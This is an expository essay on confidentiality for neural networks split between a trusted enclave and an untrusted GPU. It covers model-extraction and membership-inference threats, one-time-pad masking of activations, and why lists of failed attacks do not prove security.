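# Heuristic and provable confidentiality for neural networks split between trusted and untrusted hardware

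## How a neural network is split between an enclave and an untrusted processor

Anyone who owns a device can, in principle, copy the neural network that runs on it. Encrypting the model file prevents this only until the network starts up, because the processor works on unencrypted numbers in memory. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which most mobile applications left their models unprotected and the others encrypted only the file. A split deployment is meant to make copying harder by running part of the network inside an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment, or TEE), an area of the hardware built to keep out even the device's owner and operating system. The rest of the network runs on an untrusted processor, usually a graphics processor (GPU), which does arithmetic far faster.

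### Layers, weights and activations

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates split designs on a toy network of four layers: Conv1, ReLU1, Conv2 and ReLU2. The input is a picture, represented as a grid of numbers. Conv1, a convolution, slides a small window over the grid and takes a weighted sum of the numbers under the window at each position. ReLU1 replaces every negative result with zero. Conv2 and ReLU2 repeat these two steps, with Conv2 using its own weights. In a classifier, the final outputs are scores for the possible labels, and the label with the highest score is the answer.

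The multipliers in those sums are called weights. Training sets them and they stay fixed afterwards, so they contain whatever the network has learned from its owner's data. The values passed from one layer to the next are called activations, and they change with every picture.

Convolutions are linear layers. Write the incoming activations as a row of numbers x and arrange the layer's weights as a matrix W, and the output is the matrix product xW, sometimes with a constant added. Linear layers have a property on which several split designs depend:

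(x + r)W = xW + rW

An enclave can therefore add a secret r to x, send the sum to the GPU for multiplication, and subtract rW from the result. This method does not work for a ReLU, which is non-linear. With x = 3 and r = −5, the ReLU of the sum is 0, while the ReLUs of the two numbers add up to 3. The enclave cannot recover the right answer from that 0.

The non-linear layers need little computation. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, measured VGG16, then a standard image classifier, on a single processor thread and found that its non-linear layers accounted for about 1.5% of the computation. Language models divide similarly. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, sort the operations of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, into matrix products with weights, products between pairs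 of tokens inside the attention mechanism, and light non-linear steps such as normalisation. Recent split systems send both kinds of product to the GPU and keep the light steps in the enclave.

The network is hard to split because the layers that need the most computation also contain nearly everything the owner wants to hide. These layers multiply by weight matrices, which is the work a GPU would help with most, whereas a ReLU has no weights.

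### What an enclave protects and what it costs

*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts enclaves by how much of the machine each one covers. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program's memory. AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine. Arm's TrustZone, the usual form on phones, sets up a small separate system beside the normal one. The processor switches between a secure and a non-secure state, and the memory controller blocks non-secure software from the reserved regions. All of these enclaves are meant to keep out a malicious operating system or an administrator with full privileges.

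A remote model owner also uses attestation to check that the enclave is real and runs the right program. The hardware signs a statement of which code the enclave has loaded, and the owner checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key before releasing any secret to the enclave. Most work on split deployments assumes the enclave is perfectly secure and does not consider attacks on the hardware itself, although researchers have demonstrated such attacks.

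The usual reason given for not running the whole network inside the enclave is a slowdown of up to about 50 times, a figure that both Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues take from Tramèr and Boneh. The figure compares an SGX enclave on a desktop processor with an unprotected GPU. The enclave ran in a single thread and had 128 MB of protected memory, so it had to move a network of about 500 MB in and out in pieces. The slowdown therefore combines the enclave's overhead with the loss of the GPU, and most of it seems to come from losing the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 2 language models running inside Intel's newer server enclaves lost under 10% of their throughput compared with the same processor without protection.

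Phones and small computers have slow processors, so running a whole model inside an enclave can still take a long time. Wang and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, entirely inside TrustZone on a small Arm board. The processor needed about 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt before it could begin to answer. The board's neural accelerator read the prompt 12.5 times faster, but generated the answer only 1.3 times faster. Memory is also an obstacle, since the compressed model takes up about 8 GB and common smartphones have at most 24 GB for all their software.

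Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, would remove the need to trust an enclave, but Chrapek and colleagues put its overhead at up to 10,000 times.

### Which devices have GPU enclaves in 2026

The trade-off has changed in data centres because some GPUs are now enclaves themselves. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as generations with this feature, and describes a Rubin system that protects a rack of 72 GPUs as one unit. On Hopper, a customer could use several protected GPUs together only if the whole attached group was assigned to them. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes how the Blackwell B300 can instead divide a shared group into protected sets of one, two, four or eight GPUs.

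The speed penalty is small when the software is configured well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared protected and unprotected runs on the same B200 machine and found a throughput loss of about 1 to 3%. With stock software, the loss was 30 to 40%, which they attribute to avoidable configuration choices. Both work for Confidential.ai, but their 1 to 3% figure agrees with NVIDIA's claim of up to 98% of unprotected speed. A model owner who can rent such machines has little reason to split a model for speed.

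NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which lists GPUs validated for one type of protected deployment, includes the H100, the H200, the B200 and the server edition of the RTX Pro 6000, but no cards from the consumer GeForce line. The DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, lacks confidential computing despite its Blackwell GPU, according to a reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The protected cards are also too expensive for most homes. In June 2024, Li and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 and that of a GeForce RTX 4090 at under $2,000. AMD (2026) advertises encrypted links between GPUs and "hardware-based protections" for its MI400 data-centre series, but does not say whether these amount to a GPU enclave.

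Phones may eventually protect the whole model instead of splitting it. Wang and colleagues built a prototype in which TrustZone takes temporary control of the neural accelerator, so the protected model still runs fast. On average, it took 5 to 28% longer to produce the first word than an unprotected version, depending on the model and the benchmark. Until something like it ships widely, split deployment remains mainly a technique for phones, laptops and home computers. Zhou and colleagues explicitly exclude Hopper and Blackwell enclaves from their analysis.

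### The attacker

Recent work on these systems assumes roughly the same attacker. A company fine-tunes a public checkpoint (a pre-trained model that anyone can download) on private data and installs the result on a customer's device. The attacker is the customer, who controls the operating system, reads everything in the GPU's memory, and records every value that crosses between the enclave and the GPU. Zhou and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious adversary, the cryptographic term for an attacker who lets the computation run correctly and only watches.

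The attacker also knows, or can work out, which public checkpoint the company started from. Fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly, so the checkpoint can approximate the secret weights. The attacker can also query the model and keep the answers, usually up to a set of labelled examples smaller than 1% of the training data. Zhang and colleagues assume that the device returns only a label, without the scores behind it. All 24 popular Android applications they checked behaved this way.

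Such an attacker's success falls between a black-box baseline, where the whole model is in the enclave and the attacker sees only its answers, and a white-box baseline, where the attacker can see the whole model. No split deployment can reduce the attacker's success below the black-box baseline, because the model has to answer its users, and designers aim to come close to it.

Model extraction, or model stealing, means building a copy of a private model's weights or behaviour. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a public image classifier to spot faulty circuit boards and sells it inside an inspection camera. A buyer reads whatever weights are on the camera's GPU, takes the missing ones from the public checkpoint, and trains the resulting model on a few hundred of the camera's outputs. If this surrogate model sorts boards about as well as the original, the theft has succeeded, even if many of its weights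 differ. An attacker who can see the weights needs hardly any queries. Zhang and colleagues note that using only the model's outputs usually takes tens of thousands of queries and produces a less accurate copy.

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on scans of its cancer patients, and an insurer already holds one person's scan. If the insurer can establish that the scan was in the training set, it learns that the person was a cancer patient there, without having to extract an image from the model. Model extraction can be a first step in this attack. Zhang and colleagues first build a surrogate model, then train a small classifier to predict, from the surrogate's confidence in a record, whether the original model was trained on it.

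### Offloaded weights and activations

On the GPU, the attacker has access to the offloaded weights, which are stored either in the clear or in disguised form, and to the activations that pass between the GPU and the enclave. The two need different protection. The underlying weights stay the same for as long as the model is in use, so an attacker can study them over time and compare them with the public checkpoint. Activations are new for every input, and the enclave can hide each set with a new random r.

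Masking the weights also requires more work from the enclave at inference time than masking the input. To mask the input, the enclave can prepare r and the correction rW before the input exists. If it adds a random matrix R to the weights instead, it must compute xR after the input arrives. Zhou and colleagues point out that this takes as much work as computing xW if R is fully random, so using the GPU would save the enclave no work.

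Protecting only the weights or only the activations can fail completely. If the toy network runs ReLU1 and Conv2 in the enclave and Conv1 and ReLU2 on the GPU, the attacker can read Conv1's output as it enters the enclave and apply the ReLU, which is not secret, to get Conv2's exact input. The attacker also sees Conv2's output when it returns to the GPU for ReLU2. For each output channel, every position of the sliding window then gives one linear equation in the hidden weights. If the window covers 3 by 3 points over 64 channels, each output channel has 576 unknown weights, and a grid of 56 by 56 positions gives 3,136 equations. A single picture may well be enough to solve for all the weights. Keeping Conv2's weights in the enclave therefore achieves little unless something also hides the activations that enter or leave it. Hiding the activations but leaving the weights exposed is no better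 for the owner, because the attacker can copy the weights.

### The main designs

Split deployments fall into four broad families.

- Shielding chosen layers: the owner trains the model first, then moves some of it into the enclave (the last layers, the first layers, a random selection, or the largest 1% of the weights) and leaves the rest readable, a practice that Zhang and colleagues later found to leak badly.
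- Disguising offloaded weights: the enclave keeps the non-linear layers and gives the GPU altered matrices, for instance with their columns shuffled or rescaled, and then corrects the products that come back.
- Padding activations: the enclave adds fresh random numbers to the input of each linear layer and removes their effect from the output.
- Keeping all private weights inside: the owner leaves the public checkpoint unchanged on the GPU and trains only small additional pieces on the private data, which never leave the enclave.

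Real systems combine these methods. SOTER, a 2022 design in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, keeps a random selection of layers in the enclave and multiplies the offloaded layers by a number meant to hide their values.

Some similar systems protect the user's input rather than the model. Tramèr and Boneh designed *Slalom* for people who send private data to a cloud server. *Slalom* uses padding to hide the input from the server's GPU but leaves the weights visible there, which is harmless if the server's operator owns the model. Zhang and colleagues left *Slalom* and two other systems out of their tests because none of them can prevent model stealing. When the model runs on a customer's device, the input belongs to the attacker, and the secrets are the model and its training data.

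## What a claim of confidentiality says, and what failed attacks can show

Designers who call a split deployment secure may mean any of four things. Let V, the view, be all the offloaded weights and activations that the attacker can record outside the enclave. From weakest to strongest, the claims are:

- These attacks failed. Someone ran every attack on a stated list, and having V lifted none of them far above the black-box baseline.
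- The view helps no more than the answers do. Whatever an attacker in a stated class can achieve with V and the model's answers, some attacker in that class can achieve about as well with the answers alone.
- Breaking the scheme means solving a hard problem. A theorem turns any attacker who gains from V into a program that solves a mathematical problem which specialists believe to be infeasible.
- The view is independent of the secret. If two private models give the attacker the same answers, V has exactly the same distribution for both.

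The condition about equal answers is needed because the answers themselves depend on the weights. Cryptographers call this kind of independence perfect secrecy, and no amount of computing power defeats it. The hard-problem claim is computational secrecy, which covers only attackers with realistic computing power and fails if the problem turns out to be easy. Either kind of secrecy implies that the view adds nothing useful to the answers, provided the theorem covers every kind of gain. If the view adds nothing, every attack in the class will fail to beat the baseline. The converse does not hold, and a list of failed attacks, however long, proves none of the stronger claims.

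A theorem that bases confidentiality on a hard problem also needs to state how much work an attack would take. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, warn that a "tightness gap" can make a correct proof meaningless in practice. Suppose the theorem turns an attack into a solver for the problem that runs 2^40 times as long as the attack. If solving the problem takes 2^80 steps, the theorem guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2^40 steps, about a trillion, which an ordinary computer can manage.

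### From a list of attacks to every attacker

The largest step is from "each of these attacks" to "every attacker in the class". The usual class in cryptography contains every program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. Most of those programs have not been written, so nobody can test a scheme against them. Goldreich (2006) argues in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that a designer can justify assumptions about an adversary's computing ability but not about the adversary's strategy, since the adversary acts after the design is finished and will look for something the designer did not foresee.

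A paper can easily define security against a whole class of attacks and then test only one of them. Zhou and colleagues define model extraction as a game in which the attacker receives a number of differently disguised copies of the weights and a budget of labelled examples, and may use any polynomial-time strategy. The attacker wins if the surrogate model's accuracy comes within a set margin of the original's, five percentage points in their experiments. They then propose a new defence and test it only against the attack they had built for older schemes, without adapting that attack to the new one. They say that they claim no formal guarantee, but a reader who skims the experiment could still conclude that the defence meets the definition.

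Their game also tests something different from the claim that the view adds nothing to the answers. On an easy task, an attacker may get within five points using the answers alone, and so would win even if V leaked nothing. An attacker who works out which patients were in the training set but builds a poor classifier would lose.

A theorem is useful here only if it is about secrecy. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, a combination of two disguises is no easier to extract than either disguise alone. The theorem only compares schemes, so it guarantees very little if both disguises are weak. A blog post, *breaking provably secure systems* (2010), describes a more extreme case. A colleague of the blogger had written a formula meant to express that his operating system leaked nothing, and he planned to prove that the system satisfied it. The blogger showed him that every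 function satisfies the formula, so a proof would have established nothing about the system.

### The simulation test

There is a standard way to make "the view adds nothing" exact. Could someone without the secret have produced what the GPU sees?

An outsider knows the network's architecture, the public checkpoint and the model's answers, but not the private weights. The outsider writes a program, called a simulator, that produces a fake view. A judge receives either the real view or the fake one and has to say which it is. The scheme passes if no judge in the class does noticeably better than guessing for any private model, including one whose weights the judge knows.

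Passing the test is enough for confidentiality. Suppose an attacker who achieves something with the real view is given the fake one instead. If the attacker did noticeably worse, the judge could tell real views from fake ones by running the attack and checking the result. Passing means no judge can do this, so the attacker must do about as well with the fake view, which the outsider made without the secret.

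The argument makes no assumption about the attacker's goal, so it covers model extraction, membership inference and goals nobody has thought of yet, whereas an experiment on extraction does not test membership inference. Goldreich mentions the same method in connection with zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A small example shows how shuffling a layer's columns fails to hide it. Suppose a layer of the public checkpoint has two columns of weights, (2, 1) and (5, −3), and fine-tuning moves them to (2.1, 0.9) and (5.0, −3.2). The enclave shuffles the columns, so the GPU receives (5.0, −3.2) and then (2.1, 0.9). An outsider can produce the checkpoint's columns in random order, but cannot produce the changes of 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, which are what the company added to the public model, unless the answers happen to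 reveal them. A judge who knows the private weights can immediately tell the outsider's fake from what the GPU received, so shuffling fails even before anyone has written an attack.

The enclave can hide an activation by adding a fresh, uniformly random number to it in modular arithmetic. An outsider who hasn't seen the activation can then match the distribution of the result exactly by printing a uniformly random number, as the proof for one-time pads shows.

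A scheme can fail the test without being open to theft, because V may reveal only something harmless, such as the length of the user's prompt. The designer can then add the prompt length to what the outsider knows and run the test again. One practical merit of the test is that everything the designer has to give the outsider forms a written list of what the scheme leaks.

### The argument from failed attacks

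Most split deployments have no such proof. According to Zhou and colleagues, the designers of earlier masking schemes typically show that "a handful of obvious inversions fail" and then declare the scheme secure. Written out in full, the reasoning is:

- The attacks on the list were the strongest available.
- The tests gave the attacker the data and public models that a real thief would have.
- Later attackers will do no better.
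- Therefore V gives a thief little more than the model's answers do.

Readers can't easily judge whether the attacks were the strongest available, because the people who chose them usually also designed the scheme. Suppose the black-box baseline is 60% accuracy and three attacks that use V reach 59%, 61% and 62%. These results give only a lower bound on the leak, since they show that the best possible attack reaches at least 62%. Confidentiality requires an upper bound, such as a guarantee that no attack exceeds 62%. More trials can't provide one, because the next attack might reach 90%.

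A failed adaptive attack, one redesigned for the particular defence, is much stronger evidence of confidentiality than a failed existing attack. For example, a defence that mixes columns together will stop an attack that depends on finding columns that have only been reordered, but it may not hide much. The failure shows only that the old attack doesn't work against this defence. The evidence would be stronger if several outside groups with access to the code and an incentive to break the defence had tried and failed.

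The premise about data and public models has often been wrong. Li and colleagues surveyed split designs published from 2018 to 2023, sorted them into five groups by which part of the network the enclave protects, and rebuilt one design from each group. In the original experiments, attackers had stayed near the black-box baseline, but none of those experiments had thoroughly covered an attacker who starts from public models. When Li and colleagues gave the attacker a public checkpoint, model-stealing accuracy rose to between 3.85 and 4.56 times the black-box baseline, compared with 4.57 times when the entire model was exposed. By this measure, the designs lost between 80% and almost 100% of the protection that hiding the whole model would give. For membership inference, the ratios were 1.16 to 1.36, compared with 1.37 for full exposure. The protected layers were the same as before, but the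 attackers in the earlier experiments had less to start from than real attackers have.

The number of recordings matters too. Many schemes change their secret keys every few rounds to keep an attacker from accumulating evidence about any one key. Zhou and colleagues point out that each change gives the attacker another disguised copy of the same weights to compare with earlier ones. For light disguises, more frequent changes can therefore make recovery easier. An experiment that gives the attacker only one copy would miss this effect.

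Later attackers can read the paper that describes the scheme, reuse every attack published since, and run those attacks on faster hardware. They can also attack data recorded earlier. A customer can copy the disguised weights today and store them for years, and an attack published five years from now will work on the stored copy even if the owner has replaced the scheme on every device by then.

A company cannot revoke stolen weights as it could a leaked password. It can train a different model, but the stolen one will still work. For a product such as a classifier of circuit boards, the theft may stop mattering after five years. The fact that a particular person's scan was in a cancer hospital's training set stays sensitive for longer, so membership inference is probably the greater long-term worry.

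### Why n failures do not bound the risk by 3/n

Failed trials can put an upper bound on the chance of success if they are a random sample. When n independent trials each succeed with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failures in a row, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. This reasoning is sound for light bulbs drawn at random from a factory's output, but a list of failed attacks is not necessarily such a sample.

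The designer chooses which attacks to list, usually from those already published, so the list is not a random sample of the attacks people will try in future. The listed attacks are also seldom independent. Thirty variants of one search method that all look for shuffled columns may provide little more evidence than one trial. Later attackers will also choose their methods after seeing which ones failed, so the test results affect which attacks people try next.

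Even with a perfect random sample of attacks, the formula bounds only the share of attacks that succeed. A small share doesn't make the model safe, because a thief does not pick an attack at random. If one method in a million works and somebody publishes it, everyone who wants the model will use it.

The formula is valid, for example, when a researcher runs one fixed attack against 300 freshly chosen random masks. If the attack fails every time, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence that it breaks fewer than about 1% of such masks.

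### What an observation can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. A system that has run for years without a breach may be secure, or it may have a flaw that nobody has found yet. Herley mentions that his own six-letter password at a large online retailer had lasted fifteen years without incident.

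A single successful theft refutes the claim that shuffling the columns is sufficient to protect the weights. To refute the claim that a one-time pad is necessary, someone would have to show a model that is safe without one, and nobody can observe that a model is safe. Herley's point therefore counts against overconfident advocates of proof as well as against heuristic designers. If security advice rests on claims of necessity, the list of precautions can only grow, because new information can never show that one of them is unnecessary.

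Proofs have the same problem, because every proof begins with assumptions about the attacker. A successful attack will expose a mistaken assumption that attackers cannot do something, such as solve a certain problem. But if a proof wrongly assumes that they can do something, such as record all traffic to the GPU, Herley notes that no observation would reveal the error. The second mistake is less harmful to a model's owner, because it leads to wasted protection rather than theft.

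Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a claim would be wrong. "Our scheme resists motivated attackers" fails this standard because a defender can always say that a failed attacker lacked motivation. For a masking scheme, a defender could instead claim that nobody given 100 recorded copies, the public checkpoint, 1% of the training data and 1,000 hours on one GPU will build a surrogate more than two points above the black-box baseline. That claim would still be heuristic, but outsiders would know exactly what to try.

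*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as the philosopher Karl Popper thought scientific theories do and Imre Lakatos thought even mathematical theorems do. This seems right as a description of how researchers learn, but it offers less reassurance to a company whose model is already on customers' devices when someone finds the counterexample.

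### The case for relying on tests

A defender of testing can argue that the goal is to make theft unprofitable, and that secrecy matters only as a means to that. Suppose a thief could collect data and train an equivalent circuit-board classifier for $40,000, while breaking the mask would take a specialist six months. A rational thief would not attack the mask. Herley gives this view some support, observing that adapting an attack usually takes effort or money, and that models of attackers with realistic budgets and knowledge are very useful in practice.

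The weak point of the economic argument is that an attack can become much easier after someone first succeeds. If the specialist who spent six months on the attack publishes it with working code, the next thief may need only an afternoon. A popular scheme also protects many models, so the reward for breaking it is the value of all of them. The argument works reasonably well for a cheap model that will be out of date in a year, but badly for one trained on medical records.

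Another argument is that proofs have failed in practice. Koblitz and Menezes collect many cases, including one about Bluetooth. When two Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a secret key by exchanging points on a curve, each with an x and a y coordinate. Each device then displays a six-digit number, and the user confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this procedure is secure. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann broke it on every implementation. The devices computed the six digits from the x coordinates only, so an attacker in the middle could change both y coordinates to zero without changing the displayed numbers. A quarter of the time, both devices then ended up with a key of zero. Lindell's proof had treated each point as indivisible, and in that version of the protocol the user would have seen different numbers on the two devices during the attack.

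The encryption of web traffic has repeatedly been proved secure and then attacked. A 2001 proof left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a standard length, and in 2003 other researchers used the server's reaction to faulty padding to recover parts of messages. A revised protocol was proved secure in 2011, and a new timing attack on it followed in 2013. The assumptions behind a proof can also fail. One public-key encryption scheme relied on a new kind of equation problem, and its designers claimed that breaking it would take at least 2^80 steps. Albrecht and colleagues recovered the private keys in 5 minutes for one recommended setting and 30 minutes for another.

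Cryptographers have argued for two decades about what follows from such cases. *Another look at "provable security"* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2007) argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and misleads readers. The journal's *Editor's Note* (2007) called the article a position paper without theorems and reported that some researchers thought it unsuitable for publication there. Goldreich replied that intuition is least reliable against an opponent who deliberately creates unusual situations, so rigorous analysis matters more in cryptography than in any other field.

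The two sides disagree less about practice than their tone suggests. By 2019 Koblitz and Menezes were arguing that it is wrong to reject proofs merely because they fall short of mathematical certainty. They wrote that a proof rules out whole categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on the assumptions and on whatever the proof leaves out. For example, anyone who compared the protocol in the Bluetooth proof with the one in the devices could have found the gap, because the proof defined the protocol it covered. A list of failed attacks doesn't show a reviewer where to look for such gaps.

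### Why AES is different

The best argument for tests is that people already rely on them for widely used cryptography. AES, the standard cipher for web traffic and disk encryption, has no unconditional proof of security. People trust it because cryptographers have tried to break it and failed. *Hubristic Cryptography* (2004) quotes a textbook principle that a problem many clever people have failed to solve probably won't be solved soon. Banks rely on this kind of evidence, so it is fair to ask why it should not also be enough for a mask on a neural network.

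AES has a precise goal. Without the key, nobody should be able to distinguish the cipher from a random permutation of all possible blocks. This goal does not depend on the message's content or the attacker's purpose, and any measurable deviation counts as a flaw, even if an attacker cannot use it. For masked weights, the goal is usually low accuracy for the surrogate model, which depends on the task, the data and the skill of whoever trained the surrogate.

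AES and the masking schemes have also received very different amounts of scrutiny. AES won an open competition that began in 1997, and cryptographers have been attacking it in public ever since, knowing that a break would make their careers. Zhou and colleagues needed only about a year to break three masking schemes that had appeared at leading conferences in 2025. Each scheme they examined had its own security argument. Koblitz and Menezes explain that assumptions of this kind attract little scrutiny because, if an analyst defeats one, its promoters can substitute a slightly different one, and the analyst's work loses its value.

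Ciphers also have a safety margin. Their designers repeat the scrambling more times than known attacks can undo, so a moderate improvement in attacks doesn't break the cipher. A mask on offloaded weights has less room for such a margin, because strengthening the mask adds computation inside the enclave.

Finally, many systems depend on AES, so a single body of failed attacks supports all of them. Goldreich prefers simple, shared assumptions because people can judge whether a simple problem is hard much better than they can judge whether a complicated system is safe. Koblitz and Menezes quote a warning from Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai about the opposite extreme, a "proof" that assumes the scheme itself is secure. More than 25 years of failed attacks on AES also count as evidence for a split deployment if its enclave generates the random masks with AES and a proof shows that learning anything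 from the masked values would require telling AES output apart from random numbers.

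## One-time pads for the data sent to the untrusted processor

An enclave can hide the activations it sends to a GPU by adding a one-time pad to them, and no amount of computing power will recover them. The proof takes a few lines, as does the argument that the method still works when the GPU multiplies the hidden numbers by a weight matrix. The hard part is supplying enough pads, and several recent designs use fewer in ways that make the proof inapplicable.

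### Perfect secrecy

Claude Shannon defined perfect secrecy for ciphers in 1949. Seeing the ciphertext c, the encrypted form of a message, must not change the probability of any message x:

Pr(message = x | ciphertext = c) = Pr(message = x)

An equivalent condition is that all messages produce a given ciphertext with the same probability.

Addition modulo p, in which numbers wrap round from p − 1 to 0, satisfies this condition. Let the message x be a number from 0 to p − 1. The sender picks a pad r uniformly from the same range, independently of x, and sends c = x + r mod p. For any x and c, exactly one pad, r = c − x mod p, turns x into c, and the sender picks it with probability 1/p. Every message therefore produces c with the same probability, so seeing c doesn't make any message more or less likely than it was before. The same argument applies to a list of n numbers with n independent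 pads, with 1/p^n in place of 1/p.

Computing power does not help an attacker break a one-time pad, because trying every pad produces every possible message, and the ciphertext is equally consistent with each.

Shannon also showed that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible pads as possible messages. Each pad decrypts a given ciphertext to one message, so if there are fewer pads than messages, some messages could not have produced that ciphertext, and the attacker can rule them out.

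### Passing a pad through a linear layer

Let h be the activations that enter a linear layer, and let g(h) = hW mod p be the layer's output. If the layer also adds a constant, the enclave can do that itself at the end. The procedure is:

1. Before the input arrives, the enclave picks a pad r and computes g(r).
2. Once h is ready, the enclave sends h + r mod p to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns g(h + r).
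4. The enclave subtracts g(r).

Because the layer is linear, g(h + r) = g(h) + g(r) mod p, so the subtraction leaves g(h).

For example, if p = 257 and a layer has a single output and weights (3, 5), the activations (10, 7) give a true output of 3 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 65. The enclave adds the pad (200, 90) to the activations and sends the GPU (210, 97). The GPU computes 3 × 210 + 5 × 97 = 1,115 and returns its value modulo 257, which is 87. The enclave has already computed g(r) = 3 × 200 + 5 × 90 = 1,050, which is 22 modulo 257. It subtracts this from the GPU's result to recover 87 − 22 = 65.

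An attacker who records (210, 97) can't rule out any activations. Activations of (0, 0) with the pad (210, 97) would have produced the same message, and so would activations of (100, 50) with the pad (110, 47). All 66,049 possible pairs of activations remain exactly as likely as they were before the attacker saw the message. The returned 87 gives the attacker no more information, since anyone who has the weights can calculate it from (210, 97).

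The enclave then applies the ReLU or other non-linear step to 65 and sends the result to the next layer under a new pad.

### The conditions

The procedure depends on four conditions.

- Weights and activations are integers. A network's numbers usually have fractional parts, so the enclave's designer multiplies them by a fixed scale and rounds them, a step called quantisation.
- The true output fits the modulus. If the activations in the example were (40, 30), the true output would be 270, and the enclave would get 13. Negative numbers use up part of the range too, so p = 257 has room for outputs from −128 to 128.
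- Pads are uniform. Every value from 0 to p − 1 has the same chance, and the attacker cannot predict the choice.
- The enclave uses each pad once and then discards it.

Breaking the second condition makes the model's answers wrong, so a developer would probably notice it in testing. Biased or repeated pads are more dangerous because every answer is still correct, so accuracy tests cannot detect them.

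### Slalom

Tramèr and Boneh applied this method to neural networks and enclaves in *Slalom* in 2018. They multiplied weights and inputs by 2^8, rounded them to integers, and worked modulo the prime p = 2^24 − 3. On the networks they tested, all values stayed within 2^24, and accuracy fell by less than 0.5%. The GPU had to use double-precision arithmetic because padded numbers can take any value below p, and the product of two such numbers can need 48 bits.

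*Slalom*'s pads are pseudorandom. The enclave uses AES to stretch a short secret seed into as many pads as it needs. It can regenerate r from the seed at any time, so it stores only g(r), encrypted, in ordinary memory or on disk. Using a short seed weakens the guarantee from perfect to computational secrecy. A 128-bit seed has far fewer possible values than a layer's activations do, so Shannon's counting argument rules out perfect secrecy. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem assumes that the generator is secure, and the long record of failed attacks on AES supports that assumption.

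With padding, VGG16 ran 13 times as fast as it did entirely inside the enclave. MobileNet, a small network meant for phones, ran 5 times as fast in a variant with some non-linear steps removed. These speedups exclude the time the enclave spent computing g(r) in advance. Classifying one picture with VGG16 also requires sending more than 50 MB between the enclave and the GPU.

*Slalom* protects a user's input, but later designers adopted its pads to protect models. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) lists three such schemes: ShadowNet, SLIP and TransLinkGuard. All three add pads to activations and separately disguise or split the weights.

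### What the pad leaves visible

A one-time pad hides only the activations. The offloaded weights stay on the GPU in whatever form the designer left them. The attacker can also count the values transferred at each step, which gives the shape of each layer and, for a language model, the number of tokens. The attacker can time every step and still receives the final answers.

Activations need hiding even from a customer who is trying to steal the model from his own device and already knows the network's input. Anyone who can read a protected layer's inputs and outputs can solve for its weights, as with Conv2 in the toy network. Pads do not always hide both. If Conv1's weights are readable on the GPU, the customer can run Conv1 on his own picture and calculate Conv2's input without recording anything. Conv2's output stays hidden only if the enclave performs the next step and pads the result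 before sending it out again.

Some of the work in a language model does not suit pads. The attention mechanism multiplies activations by other activations, so both factors are new each time. Hiding h with r and k with s gives:

(h + r)(k + s) = hk + hs + rk + rs

The enclave can compute rs in advance, but hs and rk depend on the current input. Computing those two products takes about twice as much work as computing hk directly. Designers must therefore protect attention another way or leave it exposed. According to Saini and colleagues, the disguises on the weights and activations in TransLinkGuard cancel at this point, and the GPU computes attention on the true values.

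### Why noise on floating-point numbers is not a pad

Networks normally use floating-point numbers, which store a limited number of significant digits and a scale. The enclave can add random noise to these numbers and remove its effect with the same subtraction it uses for one-time pads, but the secrecy proof for the pads doesn't apply. That proof relies on the uniform distribution modulo p staying the same when shifted by any amount, and no probability distribution on the ordinary number line has this property.

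Suppose the noise is uniform between −100 and 100. An attacker who sees a masked value of 103 can infer that the activation is at least 3. Bell-shaped noise has no such limits, but an attacker can average it out by submitting the same input many times, because the network computes the same activation each time. If the noise has mean zero and a standard deviation of 1,000, averaging a million recordings gives the activation to within about 1. With proper pads, the recordings would be uniformly distributed whatever the activation was, so averaging them would reveal nothing about it.

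Adding more noise makes the answer less accurate. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 100,000,000 to an activation of 0.3 gives exactly 100,000,000, and subtracting the noise afterwards gives 0. The designer therefore has to keep the noise small enough for the network to work, but noise that small does not fully hide the activations. Using integers modulo p avoids this conflict because the subtraction is exact for every pad.

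Noise that is not a one-time pad can still support a weaker guarantee if the designer states its distribution and limits how often the attacker can sample it.

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) presents ConvShatter, a scheme that protects image classifiers mainly by breaking up and shuffling the weights. ConvShatter also adds a random mask to activations inside the enclave, runs the convolution on the GPU, and subtracts a correction computed earlier. The paper calls this a one-time pad, and the formulas match *Slalom*'s, but it may not be one. The paper specifies no modulus, no conversion to integers, and no distribution for the mask, so the proof of perfect secrecy can't be applied to the scheme as described.

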